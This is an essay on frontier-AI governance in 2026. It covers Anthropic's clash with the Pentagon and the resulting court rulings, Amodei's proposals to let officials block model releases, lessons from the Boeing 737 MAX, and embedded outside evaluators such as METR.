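Anthropic already knew what a hostile administration could do. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, after negotiations broke down, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply chain risk, and military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes the label as historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

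The Pentagon has a far stronger claim to represent the public than Dario Amodei, who was not elected. Voters choose the president, and Congress funds the armed forces. Commanders also need to know that a system will work when they use it, and a supplier that can alter its model without asking anyone may be able to change what the military can do.

Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance would violate people's rights. "Any lawful purpose" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. Amodei argues in his June essay that an AI could infer the innermost details of every citizen's life from widely available information, which civil liberties law was not written to address. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it is the department's own policy, which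 the department can revise just as Anthropic can revise its policy.

Because officials represent the public, they have the authority to decide how the country defends itself, including by buying from someone else. It is much less clear that they may force a company to sell, or ruin one that declines. Anthropic was setting a condition on what it would supply, and the Pentagon could still use another company's model for the same purpose. This argument for letting a supplier set conditions gets weaker as the number of suppliers falls. If only three companies made models good enough for military use and all three imposed the same limits, they would in effect be making defence policy. The proper remedy for a dangerous military use would then be a statute, which binds both the Pentagon and its suppliers.

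Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond. The department's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled". But Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* notes that the ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, which it was already doing.

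On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the Californian findings, but held that the designation depended on "what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic puts restrictions into Claude, and the majority found that the department could reasonably fear it would add more. The ruling therefore allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it for department work, but did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

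Losing a customer is a fair consequence of setting a moral limit, and Anthropic had no right to the Pentagon's business. But that does not justify the attempt to cut it off from other companies. A developer facing a release regulator would also have reason to worry about the appeals court's reasoning, because under some statutes a bad motive does not invalidate a decision that officials had other grounds for. A law that lets officials block models should therefore limit the grounds on which they can act, rather than leave a judge to work out their motives.

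### Amodei's proposals for a power to block

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing would have to be tested by a government agency or by government-authorised private evaluators. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

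Anthropic's accompanying framework lists limits that legislators could place on this power. An agency could act only if a required report was missing, the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, the evaluator had too little time or access, or either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could not rely on its own view of the risk. It might also have to seek every remedy through a court and apply the same standard to equally capable models.

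These limits would have made the worst features of the Fable order unlawful, because Commerce gave Anthropic no details of its concern and named no standard. They also make the evaluator very powerful. If the only evaluator to examine a model wrongly concludes that the risk is small, officials who disagree must show that the evaluator was unqualified or rushed.

In October, journalists reported that Anthropic was lobbying for a bill. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes it, an evaluator who found a sufficiently grave danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could stop a release. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that the danger had to be imminent. Then, on 30 November, Amodei published five principles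 for a broader law. The three versions differ a good deal:

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials could stop | Release, and in extreme cases continued use | Release or continued operation | Release, training or internal use |
| When | An assessment finds significant catastrophic risk, or the evaluation is missing or inadequate | Imminent risk of about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Unacceptable risk to the public |
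| Who decides | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A judge, at Commerce's request | The government, with details left open |
| State laws | Survive unless federal law is at least as strong | Some would lose their force | States could mostly go further |

The word "imminent" would make a large difference on Thursday. A beginner who got help from the imagined company's model might need months to make a weapon, so a judge could well find the danger real but not imminent and allow the launch. Anthropic said the bill represented its June framework, but in the framework, imminence was a reason to let officials act before a court had ruled, not a requirement for acting at all.

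Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with much of the November essay but pointed out that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted. He proposed writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it in public. That would be an easy test, and much better than guessing whether Amodei is sincere. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

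The November principles cover the danger from training and internal deployment, which a condition on public release misses. According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extended the period, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The law would also limit the pace of development, either by capping the computing power used for research or by barring models from passing certain levels of ability until safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

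If a developer trained such a model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep its newest model out of that research almost all the time, compared with about 15% under Anthropic's own 14-day rule. Always working one model behind would constrain researchers, but the second-newest model may still be very good at research. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, objects that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until federal regulations were in place. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states would build the technology first.

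President Trump, whose signature any of these bills would normally need, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Relying on a president's judgment instead of rules repeats the first mistake of King Rex, the ruler in Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* who decided cases without general rules.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, which Amodei chose as a model, is also the standard example of a regulator that relied too heavily on a manufacturer. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to apply its rules and approve work on its behalf, while the manufacturers continue to pay them.

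When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it added software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. During development Boeing increased how far one activation could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA officials who assessed the aircraft did not know about the change. Boeing also asked to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on another from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

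Delegation had seemed to work until then. American airlines had gone almost ten years without a major crash, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official did. But in a 2016 survey of Boeing employees with delegated authority, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Even an honest and competent engineer can hesitate to delay a launch under such pressure.

An AI company could make the same change to a model after its evaluation, by giving it new tools or loosening a filter, and the evaluation would then no longer apply to the model in use. Anthropic's framework would partly address this by requiring a new public report if a developer released a model under materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. But the developer would initially decide what counted as material.

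The FAA also failed in a way unrelated to delegation. After the first crash, its own staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It had the information and the power to ground the fleet, but did so only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and others had already acted. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees could act for it, but it is harder to legislate for officials' willingness to halt a popular product.

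### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders, who would not be on its payroll, ongoing access like an employee's. The team would use this access to verify the developer's commitments, report incidents and examine its training as well as its finished models. He compared the team to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks.

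Anthropic began giving six people from METR employee-level access on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and internal tools, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms are better than those Apollo has at OpenAI.

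Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic sets for such evaluators: expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. METR's new terms mostly concern access and publication. Karpf's objection is about independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an evaluator who sits in the same office, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. If the company's funders match its salaries, the evaluator depends on those funders instead. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, more than a bank supervisor, whose presence the government requires.

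Having too few reviewers is also a problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He would still rather have them than not. Government backing does not guarantee success either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had spotted many of the bank's weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed.

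In its June framework, Anthropic accepts that companies may shop for lenient evaluators and proposes remedies, including cooling-off periods before an evaluator can take a job with a developer, a common fund to pay evaluators, and random assignment of the best ones. Good evidence for the last two comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

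A regulator would have to check an evaluator's reasoning about what a frontier model might do next year, because it cannot repeat that judgement the way a second auditor can remeasure a chimney's emissions. It could perhaps do this by giving some models to two teams that do not confer. It would also need more than a handful of teams to choose from, but Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.
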